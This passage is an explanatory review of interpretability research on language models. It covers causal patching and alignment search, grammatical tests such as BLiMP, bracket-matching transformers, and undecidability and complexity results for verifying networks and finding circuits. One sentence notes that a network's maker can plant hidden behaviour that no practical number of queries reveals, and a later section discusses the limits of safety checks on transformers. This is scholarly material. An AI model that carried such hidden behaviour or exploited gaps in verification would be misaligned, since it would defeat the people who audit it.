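where Δ is the score of the source's ending minus the score of the base's ending. If Δ is 4 on the source, −4 on the base and −2 after the patch, the head recovers 2/8, or 25 per cent, of the preference.

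For each language, they mapped how much each head mattered, then correlated the maps within each model. Languages with agreement had similar maps. A second measure, which also works when the verb does not change, showed much less similarity between these languages and those without agreement. English was closer to the agreeing languages in the third person singular than elsewhere. This result is the most informative because the language stays the same and only the need for agreement differs.

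The maps use absolute values, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another still counts as a match. Gidi and colleagues therefore also compared what the important heads attended to. In languages with agreement, these heads gave about 29 per cent of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18 per cent in languages without it. Heads that were important in two languages had very similar attention profiles (average similarity was about 0.93). But each profile contains only three numbers (the shares for the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and most of the attention went to "everything else", so high similarity is fairly easy to get. The researchers also kept only prompts that the model got right. They note that heads found with these artificial prompts may not be the ones that handle agreement in ordinary sentences.

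### Learning which direction to swap

Patching whole components works poorly if a variable is spread over several units that also carry something else. Suppose two units in the adding network have the activations

h₁ = 0.8s − 0.6z and h₂ = 0.6s + 0.8z,

and the output is 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals s + z. The base (1, 2, 3) gives activations of 0.6 and 4.2, and the source (4, 5, 6) gives 3.6 and 10.2. Swapping the first unit gives an output of 6.6 and swapping the second gives 14.4, but the algorithm predicts 12. The network does compute s, but neither unit holds it alone.

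The solution is to swap along a direction. If **a** is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, the new activations are

**h**_new = **h**_base + [**a** · (**h**_source − **h**_base)] **a**.

Here the right direction is **a** = (0.8, 0.6). The source and base activations differ by (3, 6), and the part of this difference along **a** is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6. Adding 6 × (0.8, 0.6) to the base activations gives (5.4, 7.8), and the output is 0.2 × 5.4 + 1.4 × 7.8 = 12, as predicted. The swap changes s from 3 to 9 and leaves z unchanged.

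In a network with thousands of units, nobody can find this direction by inspection. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it. The method performs many swaps and adjusts **a** after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then test the learned direction on new pairs. They can also learn several directions at once if one is not enough to represent the variable.

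### Questions, clefts and missing objects

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", but it appears before the verb and leaves a gap after it. Linguists call this a filler–gap dependency. It also occurs in relative clauses, in clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked", and in topicalisation, as in "Actually, the boy the man liked". In many theories, all these constructions share an underlying mechanism.

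Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used DAS to test whether language models do the same. They studied seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. A typical pair was "I know who the man liked", which should end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him". The researchers learned a direction that made the model treat the second sentence like the first, then tested whether it had the same effect in other constructions.

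They measured the effect of the swap as the change in the log odds between the two continuations. If "him" is four times as likely as a full stop before the swap, and a full stop is four times as likely as "him" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 16. With natural logarithms, the score is about 2.8.

Directions learned from some filler–gap constructions also worked on constructions that the researchers left out of training. In single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better at every position on these left-out constructions than on two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement, which also links distant words but leaves no gap. The other had similar final words but no filler–gap dependency, so a direction that merely made a full stop more likely would have affected it too.

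Transfer was weaker when the training sentences involved people ("who") and the test sentences involved things ("what"), a difference that plays little part in standard accounts of these constructions. Directions from sentences with one clause also transferred poorly to the middle of sentences with two. The models' mechanism seems to be only partly shared and to depend on the words involved, which makes it less abstract than the rule in many linguistic theories.

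These models were trained on far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12. They compared questions, which are common, with topicalisation, which is almost absent from speech to children. The table gives the highest average scores after training on the full 100 million words.

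| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Even the lowest score, 6.21, corresponds to a 500-fold change in the odds. Directions again worked best on their own construction. The rare construction transferred better to the common one than the reverse, the opposite of what Desai and Nair had expected. Scores rose slowly during training, from about 0.8 after a million words to about 3 after ten million, and passed 8 only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at around 18 months, so Desai and Nair conclude that people need learning biases that this model lacks. This conclusion assumes that the score measures what the model has learned.

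### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can produce exactly the predicted output without using the network's normal mechanism. Suppose the first of two units changes with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the output equals the second unit's activation, which is 0 for every input. If the activations are (1, 0) in the base run and (5, 0) in the source run, swapping both units doesn't change the output, because the second activation is 0 in both runs.

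Now we swap along the direction halfway between the two units, (1/√2, 1/√2). The difference between source and base is (4, 0), so the formula adds (2, 2) and the new activations are (3, 2). The output rises from 0 to 2. The swap used the first unit's information about the input to change the second unit, which influences the output, although the network never connects the two. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. DAS searches for any direction that changes the output, so it can easily find such a combination.

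They found this in a language model that had to complete sentences about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient. Earlier researchers had concluded that one feedforward layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Yet patching along a direction that DAS found in that layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the entire layer increased it by 8 per cent.

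Another possible description of such a case is that the layer contains two directions that both carry the information but normally cancel out, and the swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but they find it implausible as an account of the mechanism because it would imply such cancelling pairs in nearly every feedforward layer between two communicating parts of a network. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues disputed the interpretation and argued that such effects can still be meaningful. The two sides disagree about whether something the network computes but normally cancels out is part of its mechanism.

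Makelov and colleagues did not reject DAS altogether. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Further experiments supported that direction's role in the model's normal computation, and they considered swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

### Comparing a direction with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned the comparison with whole-layer patching into a general test. They proved that if we divide a set of activations into perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping each direction add up, approximately, to the effect of swapping everything. In the dormant example, swapping along (1/√2, 1/√2) raises the output by 2, and swapping along the perpendicular direction, (1/√2, −1/√2), lowers it by 2. These add up to 0, the effect of swapping both units. So swapping one direction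 can have a larger effect than swapping everything only if the remaining directions move the output the opposite way, and a larger effect does not mean that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 places in six models, mostly on grammatical tasks. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At about 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of those changes were small.

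The usual training objective explains much of the excess, because it keeps rewarding DAS for making the predicted answer more probable. Just before the output, directions trained this way typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of replacing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the same starting points but trained the directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the results were typically within 3 per cent of it.

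Swapping a learned direction can also change where later layers attend. In one film review, swapping the whole state at the verb "cherished" produced 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the review, while swapping only the DAS direction produced 86 per cent. When the researchers held attention at its normal values, the DAS figure fell to 9 per cent, because the swap had worked by making the last word attend more to the verb.

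This affects the evidence on syntax unevenly. The agreement studies patched whole attention heads, which requires no learning, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà found their direction from the head's outputs without training it to change the prediction. Both filler–gap studies used DAS with the usual objective, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that changed attention accounted for more of the DAS effect on filler–gap tasks than on agreement. The size of the filler–gap scores and their rise during training are therefore poor measures of what the models normally do. Inflation alone does not explain why Boguraev and colleagues found more transfer between filler–gap constructions than to the controls, since the same learned directions produced both results. Swapping the whole state at the same positions would show how much of that effect the models produce without a learned direction.

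## Whether the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a possibility philosophers call multiple realisability. Kodner and colleagues take an example from a 2023 paper by Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in which two clocks look identical and always show the same time, but one is digital inside and the other is analogue. Someone who has opened only the digital clock has no reason to conclude that the other one is digital too. Kodner and colleagues add an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao, in which two students pass the same exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating.

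Everyone in the debate accepts that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Mergesort and quicksort return the same lists, and a four-state machine can accept the same strings as the two-state machine for parity. The debate is about how much this matters for language. Someone who takes the behavioural view can argue that further queries will distinguish the mechanisms, or that few mechanisms can perform a task as hard as language.

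Guest and Martin point out that a network that works as people do should behave as people do, but a network that behaves like a person may still work differently. A mismatch in behaviour is therefore more informative than a match. Children often extend a regular pattern to an irregular verb and say "feeled" for "felt". In studies of English, German and Spanish, such forms make up 5 to 10 per cent of what children produce. The opposite error, such as "wang" for "winged", accounts for about 0.2 per cent in English. Kodner and colleagues reported in 2023 that for forty years networks trained on such verbs had failed to reproduce this imbalance, even when most of their answers were right. This is evidence against those networks as models of children, but not against every possible network.

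### Pictures or descriptions in the mind

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s. People who judge whether two drawings show the same object take longer the further one drawing is rotated from the other. Some psychologists inferred that people rotate a picture in the mind, while others thought that the mind stores only descriptions. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavioural data could not decide between the two views.

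The argument starts from the fact that a theory has to specify both a representation and the processes that work on it, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose the picture theory stores a picture p and rotates it with an operation T. Let f be a translation that turns each picture into a different description and can be reversed. The description theory then stores f(p) and uses the operation

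T′ = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹,

which means: translate back into a picture, apply T, and translate the result into a description. After any number of steps, the description theory holds the description of exactly the picture that the picture theory holds, so the two give the same answers. For a clock hand, one theory turns an image of the hand by 10 degrees and the other adds 10 to a stored number. If we stipulate that both steps take the same time, the response times match as well.

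Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion, and listed five fallacies in the argument. One weakness is visible in the formula, because the description theory contains the picture theory if the only way to carry out T′ is to recreate the picture and rotate it. The timing assumption is also suspicious. Adding 170 to a number need not take longer than adding 10, so the description theory has to add small amounts one after another for no reason except to fit the data. Anderson's argument therefore works best when a theorist may postulate any process. Once there are independent limits on the processes, behaviour can favour one theory over another, just as queries can recover a network's weights only when the investigator knows what kind of network it is.

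### Shortcuts in a grammar test

Language tests are a more practical example of the problem. In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues released BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. Each set tests one grammatical contrast. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

Sentences compared to test a model's grammar have to be nearly identical, because grammar isn't the only thing that affects their probability. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, a 2019 model. GPT-2 gave "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string was about 64 times as likely because its words are more common.

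Minimal pairs control for word frequency but not for every shortcut. Kodner and colleagues inspected BLiMP's items on subject–verb agreement, which are supposed to test whether a model can connect a verb to a distant subject. In two-thirds of them, the subject is right next to the verb, as in "Most legislatures haven't disliked children." The other third have a noun in between, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." But in every item, the verb agrees with the first noun in the sentence. A model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would get a perfect score without representing any sentence structure.

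Networks do take such shortcuts when they can. Kodner and colleagues describe models that answered multiple-choice questions about images, with four options per question. The models scored 65.7 per cent with the image and the question, and 52.9 per cent when given only the answer options, while guessing would give 25 per cent. There is also evidence for the leftmost-noun rule. Baroni (2022), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, cites 2018 work by Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks made the verb agree with the first noun in some constructions where that noun was not the subject.

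Kodner and colleagues conclude that high BLiMP scores cannot show whether a model has grammatical knowledge, not that high-scoring models lack it.

### A test that separates the rules

A better test needs sentences for which the rules give different answers. The table compares the correct verb with what three rules that ignore structure predict. One uses the first noun, one uses the noun nearest to the verb, and one uses the first noun but skips any noun phrase directly after a preposition such as "near" or "with".

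| Sentence | Correct verb | First noun | Nearest noun | First noun, skipping those after prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boys … smiling. | are | are | are | are |
| The boys near the dog … smiling. | are | are | is | are |
| Near the dogs, the boy … smiling. | is | are | is | is |
| Near the dogs, the boy with the toys … smiling. | is | are | are | is |
| If the dogs bark, the boy with the toys … smiling. | is | are | are | are |

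The first-noun rule gets the first two sentences right, which resemble those in BLiMP, and the other three wrong. The nearest-noun rule also gets two right. The rule that skips nouns after prepositions gets four right and fails only on the sentence with "if". The test also needs a second version of each sentence with singular and plural reversed, because a model that always chose "is" would otherwise get three out of five right.

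A model that passed all ten sentences would not be following any of these three rules. But someone could extend the skipping rule to cover "if", then "when" and "because", and only a longer test would catch it. A list of the ten answers would also pass. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, the maker of a network can plant behaviour in it that no practical number of queries will reveal.

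Even testing every possible sentence would leave some differences in mechanism undetected. Suppose two programs use the same grammar, but one builds the sentence's tree from the words upwards and the other from the whole sentence downwards. They find the same subject every time, so no sentence can distinguish them. Such a test can show that a model follows the structural rule, at least on the sentences tried, but not how it finds the subject.

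Some evidence on real models comes from outside BLiMP. Futrell and Mahowald report that in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", GPT-2 always preferred the right verb when the subject was plural, and did so in 79 per cent of cases when it was singular. The comparable figure for people is 85 per cent. GPT-2's correct choices are consistent with the first-noun rule, which also gives "are" here, but its errors count against the rule, because a model that strictly followed it would make none in sentences that begin with the subject.

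Controlling the training data gives stronger evidence because it ensures the model hasn't seen the answer. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood next to its verb. The text had sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but none like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". A nearest-noun rule fitted all the training data, yet in the new sentences the networks gave "is" a higher probability than "are", which is good evidence against that rule. But the first-noun rule also gives "is" after "The key to the cabinets", so separating it from the structural rule would take sentences like the last three in the table.

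### Brackets and the balance condition

Theorists can describe exactly a large family of the mechanisms that would give the right answers for the Dyck language, although nobody can list all such mechanisms for natural language. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer transformers that predict the next bracket in Dyck strings of limited nesting depth.

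The obvious method is to keep a stack of open brackets. After ([], the last bracket still open is the round one, so the only closing bracket allowed next is ")". Earlier researchers had found transformers whose attention concentrated on the last open bracket, which resembles reading the top of a stack. Wen and colleagues asked whether a transformer has to work this way.

They assumed that the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. The second layer's attention then multiplies a vector from each earlier bracket by an attention weight and adds up the results. A matching pair such as [] should have no effect on what comes later, so its two contributions have to cancel out. If v_open and v_close are the vectors that the pair contributes and w_open and w_close are the attention weights, the requirement is

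w_open · v_open + w_close · v_close = 0.

For example, if v_close is −2 times v_open, the opening bracket needs twice as much attention as the closing one. Weights of 0.4 and 0.2 work, and so do 0.02 and 0.01.

The vectors stay the same whichever closing bracket the network has just reached, so the ratio of the two weights must stay the same too. That is the balance condition. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a score, so a fixed ratio of weights means a fixed difference between scores. If s(x, q) is the score that bracket x receives when the network is at closing bracket q, then

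s(open, q₁) − s(close, q₁) = s(open, q₂) − s(close, q₂)

for every matching pair and any two closing brackets q₁ and q₂.

The proof that a perfect network must meet this condition works by inserting more and more matching pairs into a string. Suppose the attention layer's sum before the insertion is (1, 0) if the last open bracket is round and (−1, 0) if it is square, and that each inserted pair adds (0, 1) instead of cancelling. After 100 pairs the sums are (1, 100) and (−1, 100). The network then rescales each sum to length 1, which gives roughly (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1). With more pairs the two become arbitrarily close, and so do the network's outputs, because the remaining layers compute a continuous function. But the correct next brackets still differ, so matching pairs must cancel exactly in any network that is right for strings of every length.

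Wen and colleagues also proved a converse. If the condition holds and the first layer's vectors are suitably independent, the rest of the network can be set to make its predictions optimal. The condition fixes only the ratio within each pair, so the amount of attention each pair receives can vary greatly. Even uniform attention, which gives every earlier bracket the same weight, can solve the task. Matching brackets contribute opposite vectors that cancel out, so the sum contains only the brackets still open, each marked with its type and depth. The feedforward part of the layer can then pick out the deepest.

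### What the trained transformers did

A theorem about possible networks does not show which ones training produces. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types nested up to four deep. All the transformers predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97 per cent of the time on similar strings, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack.

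The attention patterns also varied with the random initial weights. The researchers compared 40 networks on the same string by adding up the squared differences between their attention weights. The average difference was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for purely random patterns. When they fixed the first layer in the simple form that the theorem assumes, the average fell to 0.24. Restricting the architecture can therefore remove much of the variety, even though the theorem still allows that variety.

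On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, these networks were far from perfectly accurate, and those closer to meeting the balance condition did better. Wen and colleagues then penalised networks during training if adding balanced brackets to the front of a string changed their predictions. The penalty brought the networks closer to balance and improved their accuracy on long strings. Some of the variety among the trained networks therefore came with differences in behaviour that longer tests could reveal, but no behavioural test could reveal the variety among perfectly balanced networks.

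Examining only one part of a network does little to reveal its mechanism. In the network with uniform attention, the attention weights show no sign of nesting, because the cancellation depends on the vectors they multiply and the rest of the computation happens in the feedforward part. Someone who examined only the attention pattern might conclude that the network had learned nothing about brackets.

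Conversely, two transformers that compute quite different functions can share an identical weight matrix, so the matrix alone is not enough to identify which function its network computes. This follows from Wen and colleagues' proof that, with high probability, a large transformer with random weights can be made to closely approximate any given smaller one just by setting some of its weights to zero. They point out that neither result counts against research on circuits, because that research examines how parts work together.

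### Hard problems and few solutions

Cao, who gave the example of the two students, also proposed the main argument on the other side, the contravariance principle, with Daniel Yamins in 2021. According to this principle, the harder a problem is, meaning the more competing demands a solution must meet at once, the fewer ways there are to solve it. Different systems that solve the same hard problem should therefore tend to solve it in similar ways. Futrell and Mahowald apply this to language. They agree that a simple task such as sorting a list has many solutions, but a system that uses language has to store words, cope with new contexts and work quickly, all at once.

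The agreement test shows the effect on a small scale. All four rules, including the correct one, fit "The boys are smiling." The second sentence eliminates the nearest-noun rule, the third eliminates the first-noun rule and the fifth eliminates the rule that skips nouns after prepositions. A memorised list of answers can fit any number of sentences, but it grows with the test, so a limit on memory would eventually eliminate it. The principle therefore depends on the system's limits as well as the task's difficulty.

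Futrell and Mahowald cite vision as a precedent. In 1959, biologists found that cells early in visual processing respond to edges. Much later, a network trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors in its early layers, and its later layers resembled later stages of processing in the primate brain. Nobody had designed it to copy the brain. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that researchers still dispute how well such networks model human vision.

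Several commentaries published with the article criticised its step from vision to language. Philip Resnik argued that language is hard largely because it breaks down into very different subproblems, whereas the principle concerns competing demands within one problem. As a counterexample, he pointed out that sharks and dolphins both have to catch prey, but sharks evolved a sense for electric fields and dolphins evolved echolocation. He also asked why anyone would expect aliens who became brilliant conversationalists by reading everything ever written to have brains that work like ours.

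Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips objected more specifically that, although the probabilities language models give to words predict fairly well how hard people find a text to read, they do much less well on particular constructions, such as sentences that readers at first misinterpret. A model can therefore make good predictions on average even if its step-by-step process differs from that of people.

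Models and people may also be solving different problems. Kodner and colleagues estimate that a child hears at most about ten million words or word parts a year. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion in 2020, equivalent to 30,000 years at that rate. The contravariance principle predicts similar solutions only for similar problems, and learning from so much text may permit solutions that a child could never reach.

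In their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald defended the comparison with vision. They cited evidence that people process sounds, syntax and meaning together more than the division into subproblems suggests. They also argued that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks, because they would have to ask what catching prey requires and at what level of description the two mechanisms correspond. The second argument is a good reason to study language models, but it does not support the contravariance principle, since the scientists would learn from sharks even if the mechanisms had nothing in common. Futrell and Mahowald concede that convergence may not happen even if it is possible.

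The Dyck results suggest a more limited form of convergence. To answer correctly at every length, any network of the design that Wen and colleagues studied has to make matching brackets cancel out. All such perfect networks therefore share one abstract feature, but they need not share an attention pattern. This is compatible with Futrell and Mahowald's view that a linguistic concept such as "grammatical subject" can describe a real pattern in what a system does even if it does not correspond neatly to any single mechanism. On that view, two networks could both have subjects, in the sense that matters to a linguist, and compute them differently. Anyone who claims that two systems have converged therefore has to specify the level at which they have done so.

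### Networks as theories

Baroni argues that neural networks are better seen as linguistic theories. An untrained architecture defines a space of possible grammars, and a network trained on a particular language is one of those grammars, because it predicts which sentences speakers will accept. Many researchers instead present networks as blank slates whose success would show that learners need no innate knowledge of language.

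Baroni's main evidence is the experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni mentioned in the section on the formal view. The complete training set for one of their tasks was:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| aabaa | b |
| bbabb | a |
| aaaaa | a |
| bbbbb | b |

Both "give the middle letter" and "give the third letter" fit these four examples, but for the new input *aaabaaa*, the first rule gives *b* and the second gives *a*. Some of the architectures inferred the first rule, which is hierarchical, and the others inferred the second, which is linear. If these architectures are theories, they agree on all the data so far but differ in their predictions.

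Researchers have seldom treated network designs as linguistic theories. Baroni counted the relevant papers at a workshop on analysing language networks. In 2018, 12 of the 13 papers studied LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. In 2020, all nine studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the choice. Baroni thinks linguists will not take networks seriously as theories while researchers switch between such different designs without comment.

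Baroni also wants researchers to work out a network's mechanism and use it to predict something new about people, and he describes one study that did. Yair Lakretz and colleagues, including Baroni, examined an LSTM unit by unit and found two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement. A few units carried the subject's grammatical number to its verb, while the rest of the network used cruder heuristics based on word order. In most sentences, both mechanisms would produce the same verb form.

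The two mechanisms can be told apart with a sentence such as "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired." The few specialised units are already storing that "kid" is singular, so they cannot also store that "dogs" is plural. The form of the inner verb therefore depends on the cruder mechanism, and the nearby "toy" should make the incorrect "likes" more probable. At the outer verb, the specialised units should still produce the correct "is". The researchers therefore predicted more errors on the inner verb, although it is closer to its subject. They found this pattern in LSTMs and, more weakly, in people.

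This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a high score on ordinary sentences, because few people would have expected the shorter connection to be the harder one. But it is still indirect, since any system that can reliably store the number of only one subject might make the same errors, whatever it is made of and however it finds the subject.

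## Why proofs about grammars do not carry over to networks

Errors on well-chosen sentences can favour one mechanism over another, but only a proof covers every sentence. For the grammar of *aⁿbⁿ*, such a proof took a few lines. It is hard to do the same for a trained network because the network has no rules to reason about, many general questions about networks are impossible to answer or take a great deal of computation, and theorems about a type of network do not establish what training produces.

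### No rules to do induction on

In the induction for *aⁿbⁿ*, each step had only two cases to check. A recurrent network also works in steps, so we could try induction on the number of symbols it has read. But the induction hypothesis must then be about a list of real numbers, which are seldom round numbers after training.

Suppose a network reads some *a*'s followed by some *b*'s. One unit adds 1 for each *a* and subtracts 1 for each *b*, and the network accepts if the final total is between −0.5 and 0.5. By induction, the total always equals the number of *a*'s minus the number of *b*'s, so the network accepts exactly the strings with equal numbers of each, at every length. If training instead produces a unit that adds 1.001 and subtracts 0.999, each letter adds an error of 0.001. The network is still right on every string shorter than 500 letters, but it accepts 250 *a*'s followed by 251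 *b*'s, where the total is −0.499, and rejects 251 of each, where the total is 0.502.

We can still prove something about this network, but the proof has to track an accumulating error and holds only for inputs up to a certain length. In a network with thousands of units, the error in each unit can affect all the others, and there is no short list of cases to check.

A transformer doesn't even have a running state on which to base the induction.

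Theorists can recover discrete states by idealising the network. In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) multiplies all the weights by a number N and studies the network as N grows without limit. A tanh unit with an input of 0.5 outputs about 0.46, and multiplying the input by 10 raises the output to about 0.9999. In the limit every such unit outputs −1 or 1, so a simple recurrent network with k units has at most 2ᵏ states and is a finite automaton. Proofs about finite automata then apply to the idealised network. The trained network, however, can store information in the values between −1 and 1, and Merrill warns that real networks can learn strategies that the idealisation excludes.

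### A question no program can answer

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no program can take any recurrent language model with ReLU units and any probabilistic automaton (a finite automaton that assigns probabilities to strings) and decide whether the two always agree. The proof assumes that strings can have any length and that the network calculates with exact fractions, however many digits these need.

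The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop on that input. Marzouk and de la Higuera turn the halting problem into a question about networks.

The argument starts from a construction that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published in the 1990s, in which a recurrent network simulates a computer. One activation stores a stack of bits as a fraction. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 17/64. To put another 1 on top, the network divides by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 81/256. To remove it, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1, which gives 17/64 again. Two stacks are enough to simulate any computer, so the network can run a program while it reads symbols. One of its units stays at 0 while the program runs and becomes 1 if the program stops.

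Now suppose the network is a language model with a single letter, *a*. At each step it either outputs another *a* or ends the string, with probabilities proportional to 2 to the power of each option's score. The score for *a* is the activation of the halting unit, and the score for ending is always 0. While the program runs, both scores are 0, so each option has probability 1/2. If the program stops, the score for *a* becomes 1, and the probabilities become 2/3 for *a* and 1/3 for ending.

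This network agrees on every string with a one-state automaton that always gives each option a probability of 1/2 if and only if the program never stops. A general test for equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists. No program can compute a distance between the two either, because the distance would be zero exactly when they were equivalent.

If the network's probabilities for all strings add up to 1, we can answer the weaker question of whether the network and the automaton ever differ by more than 0.01 in the probability they give a string. A program can list strings one by one until the list accounts for at least 0.99 of the probability in each system. Any unlisted string then has a probability of at most 0.01 in both, so the two can't differ by more than 0.01 on it.

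The tolerance makes this answer less useful, because almost any long sentence has a probability far below 0.01. If we consider only strings up to a given length, the question is NP-hard. This hardness does not depend on exact fractions, since the network in the proof needs only two bits per number.

### Does a transformer accept anything?

One of the simplest questions about a transformer that accepts or rejects strings is whether it accepts any string at all. Many safety checks have this form. For example, to verify that a transformer accepts only messages in which every key is followed by a value, we can check whether it accepts any message that breaks the rule.

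*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that no program can answer this question for all transformers of an idealised kind. These transformers use hard attention, which goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions, and have exact information about each symbol's position. The proof uses tiling puzzles, in which neighbouring tiles must match and the first and last tiles are given. A small transformer can check a proposed solution, because attention can look up each tile's neighbours. But no program can determine, for every set of tiles, whether a solution of some size exists. The result still holds if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

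Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the same is true of softmax, the ordinary kind of attention, which gives every position some weight. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin report in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that Sälzer and colleagues later proved it for softmax too, again with no upper limit on precision.

Real computers use a fixed number of bits for each value, which makes it possible to decide whether a transformer accepts at least one string. If such a transformer accepts anything, it accepts a string whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size, because any longer string contains a stretch that we can cut without changing whether the transformer accepts it. A program can therefore stop searching at that length.

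The search may still take far too long. Sälzer and colleagues showed that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard when the transformer may represent positions in any way. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in exponential time if given the right hint, which here is the accepted string. A NEXPTIME-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in that class. For the repeating position codes common in practice, they proved only that the problem is no harder than those in NEXPTIME.

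### Small transformers, enormous automata

Bergsträßer and colleagues studied an even simpler transformer, in which each position attends to exactly one other position and has no information about where it is in the sequence. They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any string is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two of them accept the same strings. In the worst case, both problems require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. For deterministic finite automata, both can be solved in polynomial time.

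A program can quickly check whether a context-free grammar generates any strings, but no program can decide in general whether two such grammars generate the same strings. So we can't assume that questions about grammars always take little computation and questions about networks always take a lot.

The high cost for transformers comes from their succinctness, which means that a small transformer can describe a language that needs a very large automaton. Consider this simplified version of an example in the paper:

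0000#0001#0010# … #1111#

The string counts from 0 to 15 in binary. A transformer can check it by making each # attend to the previous # and comparing the two numbers in front of them. It also checks that the first number is 0000 and the last is 1111. Only this string, which has 80 symbols, passes.

An automaton that accepts only this string needs at least 81 states, because if it revisited a state, we could cut out the loop and get a shorter string that it also accepts. With 20-bit numbers, the transformer grows only modestly, but the string has about 22 million symbols, and the automaton needs more than 22 million states.

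The full proof places such counters in rows, so that the position in a row is a binary number and each symbol can be compared with the one above it. Each row can then hold a much larger counter. If the small counter has 10 bits, the large one has 1,024 and takes more than 10³⁰⁸ rows to finish. The smallest equivalent automaton can therefore be doubly exponential in the size of the transformer. Transformers can also be exponentially more succinct than recurrent networks that use a fixed number of bits per value.

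Automaton extraction with L\* finds the smallest automaton for a language, but for some small transformers even that automaton is too large for any computer to store. An investigator would have to accept an approximation or use another notation. One candidate is linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "every *b* comes right after an *a*". Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that translating one of their transformers into this logic produces a formula at most exponentially larger than the transformer, whereas the previous method could produce one doubly exponentially larger.

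### Searching for a circuit

An investigator who has the weights might settle for finding the circuit behind one behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed this search for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer of units feeds the next. In one version of the problem, the investigator has a network, an input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within that limit that still gives the whole network's output on that input when the rest of the network is removed.

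Checking one candidate circuit is easy because we can run it, but a network with 100 units has about 17 trillion sets of ten units to check. Many versions of the problem of finding a circuit are NP-hard. Some related problems are even harder, with a difficulty typical of questions of the form "Is there a circuit that works for every input?"

A hard problem can become manageable if some quantity stays small. Trying every set of 10 units from 1,000 takes about 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, steps by a crude count, whereas a method that needed 2¹⁰ × 1,000 steps would take about a million. Problems that allow such a saving are called fixed-parameter tractable (FPT). Adolfi and colleagues found that many circuit problems are W[1]-hard, which is evidence that no such saving exists, even when the small quantity is the network's depth, so a shallow network is not necessarily easy to search. For many of the problems,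 even finding a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest is intractable.

Less ambitious searches are feasible. A "quasi-minimal" circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks it, though it may also contain useless units and be much larger than the smallest circuit. To find such a circuit, we can start with the whole network, remove units one at a time until the output changes, and put the last one back. This takes at most about as many runs as there are units.

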